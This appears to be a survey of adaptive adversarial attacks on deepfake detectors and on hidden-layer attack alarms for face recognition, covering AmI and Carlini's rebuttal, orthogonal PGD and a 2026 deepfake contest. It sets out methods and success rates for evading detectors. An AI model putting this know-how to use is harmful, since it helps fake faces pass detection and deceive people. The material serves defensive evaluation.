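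In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on images from a coverage-guided tool. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that the networks' quality did not improve correspondingly as coverage rose, and that the tool was less effective than PGD. Research on coverage measures has continued, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still treats neuron activity as the equivalent of the code run by a conventional test.

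This dispute doesn't refute FakeSpotter, which uses neuron counts to distinguish real faces from fakes. Its accuracy on PGGAN faces shows that the counts can help with this task, even if they are a poor target for generating software tests.

The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues is more relevant as a demonstration that an attacker can use a smooth substitute to change neuron counts and fool a network at the same time. Neuron coverage has the same flat steps as MNC, but they used a penalty that varies smoothly with the activations instead of trying to follow coverage's gradient. Reducing the penalty raised coverage by an average of 17% at a threshold of 0.2, and in about 23% of the sets, every image still fooled the network.

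The same experiment is the best available evidence of a trade-off. As the weight of the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, and higher coverage often went with less natural images. But those attacks had two aims, while someone attacking FakeSpotter has only one, because steering the counts is how they change the verdict. The PGD attacks were also allowed to change each pixel value by 10% to 30% of its full range, or about 25 to 77 steps out of 255. Changes that large are easy to see, so the study doesn't show whether imperceptible changes would be enough to control FakeSpotter's counts.

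### The search for direct attacks

There appears to be no published attack on FakeSpotter, and no published success rate for an attack on DeepSonar. The closest work on voices is a conference talk, *Breaking Fake Voice Detection with Speaker-Irrelative Features*, in which Liu, Hai and colleagues list DeepSonar among the leading detectors and say that background noise significantly affects all existing approaches. They suggest that noise from recordings of real people may help fake voices pass as real. This fits the performance losses that DeepSonar's designers measured with wind, rain and footsteps, but it doesn't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

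For images, *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (2023) comes close to repeating FakeSpotter's robustness tests with an attacker in control. It applies blur, noise and exposure changes, each calculated to bring a fake's statistical features closer to those of natural images. FakeSpotter withstood two of these three changes when Wang and colleagues applied them without regard to the detector, but a detector that tolerates ordinary blur may still fail on blur that an attacker has designed.

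The lack of published attacks on FakeSpotter is weak evidence that it is robust, because researchers usually attack detectors that are popular or easy to obtain, and FakeSpotter's image collection is not public. In the year FakeSpotter appeared at a conference, Carlini and Farid called on designers of forensic classifiers to account for an adversary in their defences. Athalye and colleagues had already written that a robustness claim needs a stated limit on how much the attacker can change the image, a stated level of access for the attacker, and a test with an adaptive attack designed to disprove the claim. Nobody seems to have made or tested such a claim for FakeSpotter, for example that it still catches 90% of fakes when a white-box attacker can change each pixel value by one step.

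## Hidden-layer alarms for altered images, and attacks designed to avoid them

Researchers have attacked several of the alarms that use a network's activations to detect altered images, so there is better evidence for these than for FakeSpotter on how well they work against an attacker who knows about them. Most of that evidence comes from networks that classify everyday objects. Two of the main alarms built for face recognition have been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to avoid them.

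### Distance from the average clean face

Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, reason that an attack that changes a network's output must also change the responses of the hidden layers that produce it. Their alarm therefore measures how far each layer's response is from its average response to clean faces.

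They calculated the averages from 40,000 frontal photographs. For a new image, the alarm compares each neuron's output with that neuron's average and adds up the results for the layer:

distance of a layer = sum over its neurons of |output − average| / (|output| + |average|).

Each neuron contributes between 0 and 1 to this sum, known as the Canberra distance. Suppose a layer has three neurons with average outputs of 2, 10 and 0.1, and a new image produces outputs of 4, 12 and 0. The contributions are 0.33, 0.09 and 1, so the distance is 1.42. The third neuron contributes the most, even though its output differs from its average by only 0.1.

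A neuron that outputs zero always adds exactly 1 to the distance, unless its average is also zero. If the alarm measures activations after ReLU, which turns negative sums into zeros, much of the distance may be a count of neurons that output zero. The distance would then be similar to neuron coverage, but it keeps more information than FakeSpotter's counts because it compares each neuron with its own average.

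The version of VGG-Face used here has 20 hidden layers, so the alarm reduces each image to 20 distances. Goswami and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate clean faces from altered ones using these distances. The training set had 10,000 of each.

Goswami and colleagues altered faces in five ways. They added a grid of thin black lines, flipped the high-order bits of random pixels, put a black band over the eyes, masked the forehead and brows, or masked the beard area. These changes required no gradients or knowledge of the network, though they describe this as "playing the role of an expert level adversary". They also tested two calculated attacks, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and a universal perturbation.

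Even the simple changes made VGG-Face much worse at matching faces. In PaSC, a collection of 4,688 photographs, it correctly matched 54.3% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold where it wrongly matched 1% of pairs showing different people. That 54.3% fell to 3.2% when Goswami and colleagues added grid lines to half of the photographs, and to 1.3% when they flipped bits in half of them instead.

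With VGG-Face, the alarm classified 99.7% to 99.9% of PaSC images correctly, depending on the kind of simple change. Half of the images were altered, so guessing would have scored 50%. On MEDS, a collection of 858 photographs, the alarm was only 84.4% to 86.8% accurate. Goswami and colleagues blame this partly on MEDS photographs with very bright or dark lighting, which the alarm tended to flag by mistake. The alarm is prone to this mistake because it compares every image with one average face.

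The alarm also detected the calculated attacks better than two earlier methods. But its training data contained the same kinds of alteration as the test data, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect an unfamiliar kind. Goswami and colleagues don't report testing the alarm against attacks designed to avoid it.

### Switching off the affected filters

When the alarm flags an image, the system switches off some of the filters in the network's convolutional layers and tries to recognise the face anyway.

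Goswami and colleagues chose them by comparing each filter's responses to altered faces with its responses to the clean versions. They picked the layers with the largest total differences and set the weights of the most affected filters in those layers to zero. The system also smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its 5-by-5 neighbourhood. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that each network matched correctly, again with 1% false matches. LightCNN is a second, shallower face recognition network.

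| Network and collection | Clean images | Altered images | Altered images after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3% | 14.6% | 24.8% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3% | 41.6% | 61.3% |

The repair recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the lost matches. Goswami and colleagues give only the combined effect of the two steps, so some of the gain may come from the smoothing. The system repairs only the images it has flagged, so an attacker who avoids the alarm also avoids the repair.

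### Following a face through sixteen layers

Goswami and colleagues mainly studied attacks that make a network misclassify a face. Most face recognition systems instead compare an image's features, which are the output of a late layer, with stored features. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) tested an alarm against attacks on both kinds of system.

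Their network has 16 blocks of layers, and their images show 500 people. For each person and each block, they choose a representative set of activations, either the average over that person's photographs or the medoid, the real example closest to the others. When a new image arrives, the alarm measures the distance from its activations to all 500 representatives at each of the 16 blocks, which gives 8,000 distances.

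These numbers trace the image's path through the network. A clean photograph should end up close to the right person's representative, while an altered one may start out like the true person and end up close to someone else. A small neural network learns to tell the two kinds of path apart. The best version was an LSTM, which processes a sequence in order, in this case block by block.

The first attacks treated the network as a classifier. BIM repeats the FGSM step several times, and MI-FGSM also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. C&W, developed by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong identity, and an untargeted one for any wrong identity. The table shows the AUC of the version that did best on average.

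| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| C&W | 0.904 | 0.599 |

The alarm worked well when the attack pushed the face far towards a chosen identity. It did little better than guessing on untargeted C&W images, which usually end up just inside the nearest wrong identity. Massoli and colleagues suggest that a distance-based alarm has trouble with these images because they have moved so little. The high scores also include some easy cases, since BIM and MI-FGSM could change each pixel value by between 8 and 77 steps out of 255.

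The second type of attack changes an image until its features resemble those of another person's photograph. It was much more dangerous to a system that compares features. Changing each pixel value by at most 5 steps raised the share of different-person pairs that the system accepted as a match from 4.0% to 92.8%. Targeted C&W images didn't raise the share.

Massoli and colleagues had trained their alarms only on the classifier attacks, so it is encouraging that the best one had an AUC of up to 0.98 on targeted feature attacks. On untargeted ones, no version did better than 0.70, and some were close to 0.5. The feature attacks were designed to fool only the recognition system, not the alarm, so this alarm hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack either.

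### Fooling the network and the alarm together

An adaptive attacker has to make the network give a wrong answer while keeping the alarm's score below its threshold. Let L be the network's loss, defined here so that it falls as the network moves towards the answer the attacker wants. Let g be the alarm's score, which is higher for more suspicious images. The standard attack solves this problem:

minimise L(x + d) + w × g(x + d), with no pixel value changed by more than e.

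The weight w sets how much the attack prioritises avoiding the alarm relative to fooling the network. w is hard to choose because these goals can conflict. The change that fools the network most efficiently may also produce the most unusual activity in its hidden layers.

An imaginary image with only two values is enough to show the problem. Suppose that raising the first value by 1 raises L by 2 and lowers g by 1, while raising the second value by 1 has no effect on L and raises g by 1. The combined score then rises at a rate of 2 − w with the first value and w with the second. A gradient step lowers each value by its rate, with these results:

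| Weight w | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | +2 |
| 0.5 | −3 | +1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | +2 | −4 |

Both scores fall only if the weight is between 1 and 2. Below 1, the attack makes progress against the network but raises the alarm's score. Above 2, it lowers the alarm's score but pushes the network back towards the right answer.

The useful range of weights also moves as the image changes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that in the worst case no single weight works throughout the attack. They call the typical failure "perturbation waste". For example, the attack uses up its limited pixel changes pushing the alarm's score far below the threshold while the network still gives the right answer.

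### Three hidden-layer monitors among ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They concluded that an attacker can evade any of the ten by targeting it specifically. By their count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Three of the ten detectors use the classifier's hidden layers. Metzen and colleagues attached a second neural network to the inner layers of an image classifier and trained it to recognise altered images. It detected 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. When Carlini and Wagner used the stronger C&W attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones, even though the attacker did not know about the detector.

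An attacker with full knowledge of the detector then defeated it completely. The changes had to be 34% larger on average, but people still couldn't see them. Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much. In a test on handwritten digits, 84% of the images that evaded one copy of the detector also evaded another copy trained on different data. That share rose to 98% when the attacker made somewhat larger changes.

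The second monitor, by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, computes a statistical summary of each convolutional layer and flags an image if any layer looks suspicious. Carlini and Wagner trained it to catch images altered with their own attack, C&W, and found that it wrongly flagged 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs. This made it useless on these two collections, even against images that were not designed to evade it. Li and Li had tested it on larger photographs and against an older attack.

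Feinman and colleagues designed the third, which uses only the last hidden layer. It compares an image's activations there with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if they are too dissimilar. This failed on the colour photographs, where 80% of the altered images scored as more typical than their originals. It worked on digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who adapted to it could still evade it on digits, but the changes had to be 86% larger than on an unprotected network, large enough that people could begin to notice them.

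Feinman and colleagues also proposed the detector that held up best. It runs an image through the network many times, disabling a random selection of neurons each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It compares the network's final answers, so it isn't a hidden-layer monitor in the same sense, but attacks on it show how much the attacker's choice of objective matters. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack. They traced the problem to a badly scaled objective and replaced it with one designed to fool many copies of the network at once, each with different neurons randomly disabled. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

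The attack on this detector needed changes about five times as large on colour photographs, though they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered the detector the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken. Goswami and colleagues compared their face alarm with this detector and one other method. Their alarm did better than this detector, but the alterations weren't designed to evade either of them, so the comparison doesn't show which would be harder to evade.

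### Dense-Layer Analysis

*DLA* introduced Dense-Layer Analysis, a later monitor in the same tradition as the one by Metzen and colleagues. The method runs clean and adversarial inputs through a network, records the activations in its dense layers (the fully connected ones, usually near the end), and trains a second network to distinguish the two kinds of input. Like FakeSpotter, the method grew out of research on neuron coverage, but its second network receives the activation pattern and not just a count. *DLA* reports tests on images, text and audio.

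Bryniarski and colleagues attacked it with two methods that need no weight. The first, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time, so it makes no changes for a goal it has already met. If the network doesn't yet give the wrong answer the attacker wants, the next step lowers only L. Otherwise, it lowers only g.

But each step may undo part of the one before. The second method, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each step that would affect the other score. In the two-value example, a step of length 1 in the direction that lowers L fastest reduces L by 2 but raises g by 1. The corrected step of the same length reduces L by only 1.4 but leaves g unchanged. If the two gradients were exactly opposed, the correction would remove the whole step, but in an image with thousands of values there is usually some other direction to take.

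Bryniarski and colleagues used the original designers' code and trained models. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a randomly chosen wrong answer and the alarm did not flag the image. The table shows the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10 when the alarm wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

| Attack | Changes of up to about 2.5 steps out of 255 | Changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 |
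|---|---|---|
| Selective | 83% | 100% |
| Orthogonal | 37.4% | 100% |

The original evaluation had implied that the attack would succeed at most 13% of the time at the smaller limit. Even with an alarm strict enough to flag half of all clean images, the selective attack succeeded 86.5% of the time at the larger limit. The team that designed Dense-Layer Analysis checked the altered images and confirmed the result.

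The simpler selective method was clearly better here at the smaller limit, so avoiding wasted changes seems to have mattered more than stopping one step from undoing another. Bryniarski and colleagues usually got better results with the orthogonal method against the other defences where they tried both, but they warn that neither method will suit every defence.

One of those other defences also monitors activations. Its designers train hidden patterns into a network as traps, in the hope that an attack will move towards them. The alarm checks whether an image's activations resemble the signature of a trap. Against FGSM it had an AUC of 0.994, and its designers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The orthogonal attack succeeded every time at the same limit on pixel changes, with 5% of clean images flagged.

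### How far the results carry over to faces

These adaptive attacks all targeted general image classifiers, mostly on tiny images sorted into ten classes. Face recognition would probably give similar results, because the attack needs gradients from the alarm's score back to the pixels, and both face alarms should provide them. The distances they measure vary smoothly with the outputs of active neurons, whereas FakeSpotter's counts change in jumps. The Canberra distance may give no gradient for silent neurons, but an attacker can still work on the active ones or use a smooth substitute for the distance.

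Face images also give the attacker more values to change, since a face image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. The feature attack by Massoli and colleagues shows that changing pixel values by a few steps can make a late layer of a face recognition network respond much as it does to another person's face. An adaptive version would also minimise the alarm's score.

That would be harder than matching one layer, since the alarm monitors 16 blocks and the earlier ones may still reveal the attack. An attack that works on a classifier may also fail on a system that compares features, as C&W largely did in the same experiments. An adaptive attacker would have to replace L, the classifier's loss, with the distance to the target person's features. For these two face alarms, nobody appears to have measured how large the changes to the image would need to be, or whether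 people would notice them. AmI, another monitor of a face recognition network, was tested against an adaptive attack.

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) reports that detectors designed for object recognition often miss attacks on feature-extraction networks, such as those used in face verification.

*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) tested several such detectors on faces. One detector examines how an image's activations relate to those of nearby examples. After training on FGSM faces, it had an AUC of 0.82 on new FGSM faces from a high-resolution collection but only 0.53 to 0.59 on seven other gradient attacks. Another detector uses Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how unusual a set of activations is. Its AUC was between 0.87 and 0.95 on gradient attacks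 in two collections, but fell to 0.72 and 0.78 on two attacks that use an image generator to add make-up or similar natural-looking changes.

These figures may be weak evidence about successful attacks, because Wang, Xian and colleagues limited the gradient attacks to changing each pixel value by at most 5 steps, and they appear to report that fewer than 1% succeeded at that size. Their own detector works directly on the image and needs no access to the face recognition network. It scored higher on every attack but failed on faces from a different collection. None of the ten attacks in their main tests targeted a detector.

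### Newer monitors and adaptive tests

Papers on newer hidden-layer detectors still often report results mainly for standard attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), for example, adds small networks that make clean and altered images easier to separate in the hidden layers. It reports results for FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks). In their usual form, all four target only the classifier.

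Other researchers now design or test alarms against adaptive attackers. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the alarm on images optimised to evade it, and describes Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal method as one way to attack such an alarm.

A hidden-layer alarm trained on one network may stop working when the operator replaces that network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this weakness with a detector that summarises several layers as points in a graph and learns how the points relate to each other. When the operator installs a new network, the graph part of the detector stays fixed, and small added modules translate the new network's activations into a form the graph part can use.

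They tested this on three collections of small images, with four attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together. Overall, the transferred detector had a higher AUC than one trained from scratch on the new network, although training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce. These results compare two ways of replacing an alarm under adaptive attack, and don't show that either alarm is secure.

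Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Few Large Shifts* that an adversarial perturbation often grows suddenly between two neighbouring layers. Across 12 combinations of network and image collection, 87.5% of attacked images had at least one jump beyond the normal range, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes.

Their detector looks for signs of such jumps without needing the original image. Small networks trained only on clean images reconstruct earlier layers from the last hidden one. Reconstruction errors tend to be similar across layers for a clean image, while an altered image often produces one or a few very large errors. A second test slightly transforms the image and checks whether the network's output changes more than expected from its hidden layers.

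The combined detector did well against standard attacks on everyday photographs. An adaptive attacker has to keep both kinds of inconsistency small while fooling the network. Yun and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, but in their abstract they claim strong detection only for the standard ones.

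## AmI, a defence built on selected neurons, and the dispute over its failure

Goswami et al. and Massoli et al. trained their attack detectors for face recognition on altered images. AmI, which Tao, Ma et al. (2018) introduced in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, needs no altered images for training. An adversarial perturbation leaves a face looking the same to people. In one of the paper's examples, a perturbed photograph of the actress Isla Fisher made a network recognise her as the actor A.J. Buckley. The network can't have based this answer on her eyes, nose or mouth, which had barely changed. AmI therefore tries to check whether an answer depends on features that people can see.

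### Finding the neurons for a nose

Tao and colleagues used four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. To find the neurons tied to the nose, they first pasted other people's noses into a photograph of a face and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. They kept the neurons that changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into other people's faces and looked for neurons that changed by no more than the median. They called a neuron that met both conditions a "witness" for the nose.

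Suppose a layer has four neurons, whose activations change by these amounts:

| Neuron | New nose, same face | Same nose, new face | Witness for the nose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | No |

The medians are 3.5 and 4.5, so only neuron 1 meets both conditions. Neuron 2 responds to the nose but also to the rest of the face, and neuron 3 hardly responds to either.

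Tao and colleagues reported that ten photographs were enough to find the witnesses. They used the VGG-Face network, whose layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons, and found fewer than 20 witnesses for each attribute in every layer.

To check the witnesses, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell from these neurons alone whether an image contained the attribute. It was 93.5% to 99% accurate on one collection of photographs and 84.5% to 97.5% on another, which showed different people. But the check didn't cover images altered by an attacker, where a neuron that responds to noses in ordinary photographs may behave differently.

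### The second copy

AmI then makes a second copy of the network. The copy keeps the same weights and needs no further training, but it increases the output v of every witness neuron:

new output = v × (1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β × σ))).

Here min is the smallest output among the layer's witness neurons and σ is the standard deviation of their outputs. Tao and colleagues set β to 60, and smaller values strengthen the witnesses more. If a neuron's output is three standard deviations above the minimum, a β of 60 multiplies it by about 1.2, and a β of 5 by about 1.6.

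The copy also slightly weakens other neurons whose outputs are above the witnesses' average. A neuron ten standard deviations above that average loses about 10% of its output.

Every image goes through both networks. AmI accepts the answer if both produce the same identity and otherwise rejects the image as adversarial. Giving more weight to the eyes, nose and mouth should change the answer for an adversarial image but not for a genuine photograph. AmI doesn't produce a score with an adjustable threshold, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms or fewer missed attacks has to change settings such as β.

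### The designers' own test

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face against seven kinds of attack, with 100 altered images for each. One attack added a visible patch to the picture, and another added a pair of glasses. The other five were FGSM, BIM and three versions of C&W, one for each of the usual measures of a perturbation's size.

AmI caught 94% of the altered images on average. The rate was lowest for the glasses, at 85%, and reached 100% in one of the C&W tests. It flagged 9.91% of clean photographs from the collection used in the main test and 8.97% of 1,000 clean photographs from another collection. Feature squeezing, an earlier method that checks whether the network's answer changes when the image is smoothed or has fewer colours, caught 55% and flagged 23.3% of clean photographs.

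Carlini and Farid considered even a false positive rate of 5% high, and AmI's is 9.91%. In another test, Tao and colleagues removed the witnesses for one attribute at a time. Detection usually fell by less than five percentage points, which they took as a sign of robustness, but the share of clean photographs wrongly flagged rose to between 18% and 27%.

All seven attacks targeted only VGG-Face. Tao and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's work on breaking ten detectors, among other papers on attacks, but they don't report a test in which the attacker knows about AmI. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published three reviews of it, but no reviewer asked for such a test. The reviewers raised the choice of attributes, overlapping features such as beards and glasses, and loose wording. One reviewer said they weren't an expert on adversarial methods.

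### Carlini's one-word abstract

NeurIPS had selected the paper as a spotlight, which put it in the top 3% of submissions. A few months later, Carlini (2019) replied with *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose entire abstract is "No."

Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and computed a perturbation that made the original network classify the photograph as that person with high confidence. He ignored AmI's second copy of the network at this stage. He then checked whether both networks produced the same wrong identity, and if they didn't, he started again. The attack always succeeded eventually, with a median of 25 attempts. Carlini therefore reports a detection rate of 0%, lower than AmI's 9.9% false positive rate on clean photographs.

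Carlini's attack succeeded with only small changes to the images. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* states no limit on such changes, but Tao and colleagues told Carlini that they had meant 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, and his attack stayed within that limit. In another version of the reply, Carlini notes that most earlier work allowed 8 steps.

Carlini calls the attack "defense-oblivious", as it didn't depend on an objective tailored to AmI. This corresponds to the weakest of the three attackers that he and Wagner had proposed for testing defences. The attack's success is especially damaging to AmI because better-informed attackers should do at least as well.

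But Carlini's attack is adaptive in one respect. He ignored AmI when computing each perturbation, then kept only the images that it accepted, which an attacker unaware of the defence wouldn't do. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, a median of 25 attempts implies a success rate of about 2.7% per attempt. AmI would then stop about 97% of attackers who tried only once. This is close to the 94% that Tao and colleagues reported, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

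AmI's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether attackers can retry unseen. VGG-Face and AmI's code are both public, so someone attacking that combination could test images privately and submit only one that works. If the operator used a private network and blocked anyone after three rejected images, only about 8% of attackers would succeed, on the same assumption about chances. Attackers could still improve their odds by using a substitute network, and Carlini didn't test this case.

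Carlini also counted any wrong name as a success. That is enough to avoid recognition but not to impersonate a particular person. He claims only that AmI fails against untargeted attacks, and his reply gives no success rate for targeted ones.

He expected an attack aimed at both networks to be much more efficient and to succeed just as often, but he didn't run one, partly, he says, because Tao and colleagues had written AmI in Caffe, a machine learning framework he didn't want to use. His expectation is plausible because the second copy has the same weights as the original and changes the neurons' outputs by mostly smooth formulas, so an attacker should be able to compute gradients through both networks and minimise a combined objective.

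The result also counts against AmI's premise that strengthening the neurons for the eyes, nose and mouth changes the network's answer for an adversarial image. For the images that evaded detection, the copy with those neurons strengthened identified the same wrong person as the original network. Nothing prevents a perturbation from changing the activations of those neurons too, as with FakeSpotter's counts.

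### Re-examinations with other settings

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) defended AmI in part, reporting that it could still detect Carlini's attack with different hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose by hand. Qian Ma withdrew the paper nine days after first posting it. Ma and Ye (2025) then published a fuller re-examination, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

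Ma and Ye couldn't reproduce the original detection rates using the published code and images with β set to 60. They could match those rates only by choosing different values of β for different attacks. The patch and glasses attacks each appear twice in the table because Tao and colleagues tried two target identities.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Ma and Ye, β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
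|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye take this as a sign that Tao and colleagues had adjusted β to get their results. The match doesn't prove it, because adjusting a single setting that raises or lowers the detection rate can reproduce many different figures. Tao and colleagues say they chose their settings on 100 clean photographs. Whether or not they adjusted β in 2018, an operator can't choose it separately for each attack without knowing which attack is coming.

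Ma and Ye also used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 images with the C&W attack. They report results for 4,264 of them at β = 60 and for all of them at β = 5.

| Result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the original network | 13 | 1,320 |
| Of these, flagged by AmI | 10 | 1,320 |
| Images that the original network named correctly | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Of these, flagged by AmI | 10 | 4,948 |

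With β at 5, AmI caught every image that had fooled the original network, including the three that it had missed at 60. But it also flagged 92% of the images that the original network had identified correctly. Ma and Ye count these as false positives, although the images contain perturbations that failed to fool the network. The rate for clean photographs could be lower, but Ma and Ye don't report it. The lower setting may have caught more attacks mostly because it flagged nearly every image.

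Another problem is that 0.3% of the images fooled the original network in one column and 20% in the other, even though β affects only the second copy and can't change this rate. The columns cover different numbers of images, but Ma and Ye don't explain why the extra ones succeeded so much more often. Even 20% is low for an attack that is supposed to fool the original network before AmI becomes relevant, so most of these images hardly tested the defence.

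Ma and Ye also wrongly criticise the original test for using only adversarial images and ignoring false positives. Tao and colleagues reported the false positive rate on two collections. A more serious problem is that the new experiments don't show how many clean photographs AmI would flag at each tuned setting.

### Operating systems and frameworks

AmI's results also varied with the software. Tao and colleagues had added a version of their code for PyTorch, another machine learning framework, and Ma and Ye compared it with the Caffe version. They reported that AmI detected two of the three images that fooled the original network on Windows, two of four on a Mac and none of four on Linux.

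These numbers are too small to give reliable detection rates. The Linux computer also ran Caffe while the other two ran PyTorch, so the low result on Linux could be due to either the operating system or the framework. Ma and Ye suggest that part of the difference comes from VGG-Face, because its Caffe and PyTorch versions aren't equally accurate. An operator would still have reason to retest AmI after any software change, since a modest difference in either network's output can change whether the two agree.

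### Why a new setting doesn't rescue AmI

Ma and Ye point out that Carlini evaluated AmI on images that it had already failed to detect. This is a fair objection to treating the 0% detection rate as the share of all attempts that AmI would catch, but a weaker one to the attack itself, because a real attacker would also keep only the images that work.

It also makes AmI's success on the three missed images less impressive. They were the ones that had happened to get through with β at 60. If each had only a 2.7% chance of getting through at a new setting, AmI would catch all three about 92% of the time, even if the new setting was no better than the one Carlini attacked. This assumes that an image's chances of getting through at the two settings are independent, which is probably not quite true.

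The 1,320 images are better evidence for the lower setting. At Carlini's rate, about 36 of them should have passed, but none did, so retrying at random would probably take much longer with β at 5. But Ma and Ye appear to have tested only images computed on the original network alone, and they don't report an attack designed for the new setting. An adaptive attacker would include the strengthened copy in the calculation and search for an image on which both networks agree, instead of relying on chance to find one.

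An operator could try to keep β secret or vary it at random. The attacker could then look for a perturbation that works across many values of β, much as Hussain and colleagues averaged over random transformations so that their perturbations would survive compression. Nobody appears to have measured how well this would work against AmI. In any case, the operator couldn't use the lower setting unless the rate for clean photographs turned out to be far below 92%.

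The re-examinations therefore show that Carlini's result holds for particular settings, but not that any usable setting is secure. They also weaken the original case for AmI, because its published detection rates seem to depend on choices that *Attacks Meet Interpretability* didn't report.

### Evaluating a network with a second copy

A more recent defence has a similar structure and a much more demanding test. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an image classifier unchanged and train a copy of it on images designed to fool the original and challenge the copy. The system rejects an image if the copy assigns too low a probability to the original's answer. The operator sets the threshold using clean images, which fixes the false positive rate in advance at about 5%.

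The attacker knows this rule and tries to fool the classifier and avoid rejection at the same time. With changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, between 51% and 58% of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the second network, depending on the attack and the image collection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the system caught only 22% to 29%.

These results are more useful to an operator than AmI's 94%, although they look far worse. They give the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, against an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. AmI's 94% applies to attackers who ignore the defence and don't retry, and at that detection rate AmI flags nearly 10% of clean photographs. The two systems guard different kinds of network, so the figures can't show which defence is stronger.

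Even this test depends on the type of attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the second network only on perturbations that limit the change to each pixel value. When they limited the Euclidean distance instead, about 95% of successful attacks passed the test on two of the three collections, and 38% on the third.

Who runs the attack also matters, because designers, though they know their own system well, have little incentive to keep improving an attack that has already failed. Carlini urges them to find out why it failed before they credit the defence, since they may have applied the attack incorrectly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. Carlini, an outsider, broke AmI with a standard attack and repeated attempts, which the designers could have tried themselves.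 He thanked Tao and colleagues for releasing their code, which allowed him to do this quickly.

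## The ImageCLEF 2026 contest: attacks on many detectors and three attempts to flag them

A contest can separate designing a defence from attacking it. ImageCLEF, which runs image analysis contests, held its first deepfake contest in 2026. Teams spent a month making fake faces and then a month building detectors. The organisers ran the detectors on the fakes to evaluate both. A parallel contest used voices.

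Each team had to produce 1,002 images of 335 people. Its score was the quality of the images multiplied by the rate at which they evaded detectors, with other teams' detectors weighted at 70% and the organisers' own at 30%. Quality measured how closely the images resembled the right person and matched a required arrangement of facial features. The detectors had to classify 24,404 images as real or fake, and the organisers supplied no training data.

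Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe an adversarial attack on the contest's detectors in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. The paper is one team's working notes, which CLEF, the conference that hosts ImageCLEF, defines in its *Submission Instructions* as a peer-reviewed report on contest experiments. The ImageCLEF programme also lists an overview by the organisers and papers by five other teams. None of those titles mentions adversarial perturbations, and nobody appears to have repeated the team's experiments.

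### One perturbation for twelve detectors

The team made its faces with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, and then altered each image with PGD. The attack lowered a weighted sum of the scores of twelve detectors, to which the team had full access:

minimise w1 × f1(x + d) + … + w12 × f12(x + d), with no pixel value changed by more than 2/255.

The weights balanced detectors that were easy to fool against harder ones. Like Hussain and colleagues, the team averaged over random transformations, here resizing and simulated JPEG compression.

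| Detectors | Share of fakes that passed as real |
|---|---|
| The twelve targets | 83.4% to 100% |
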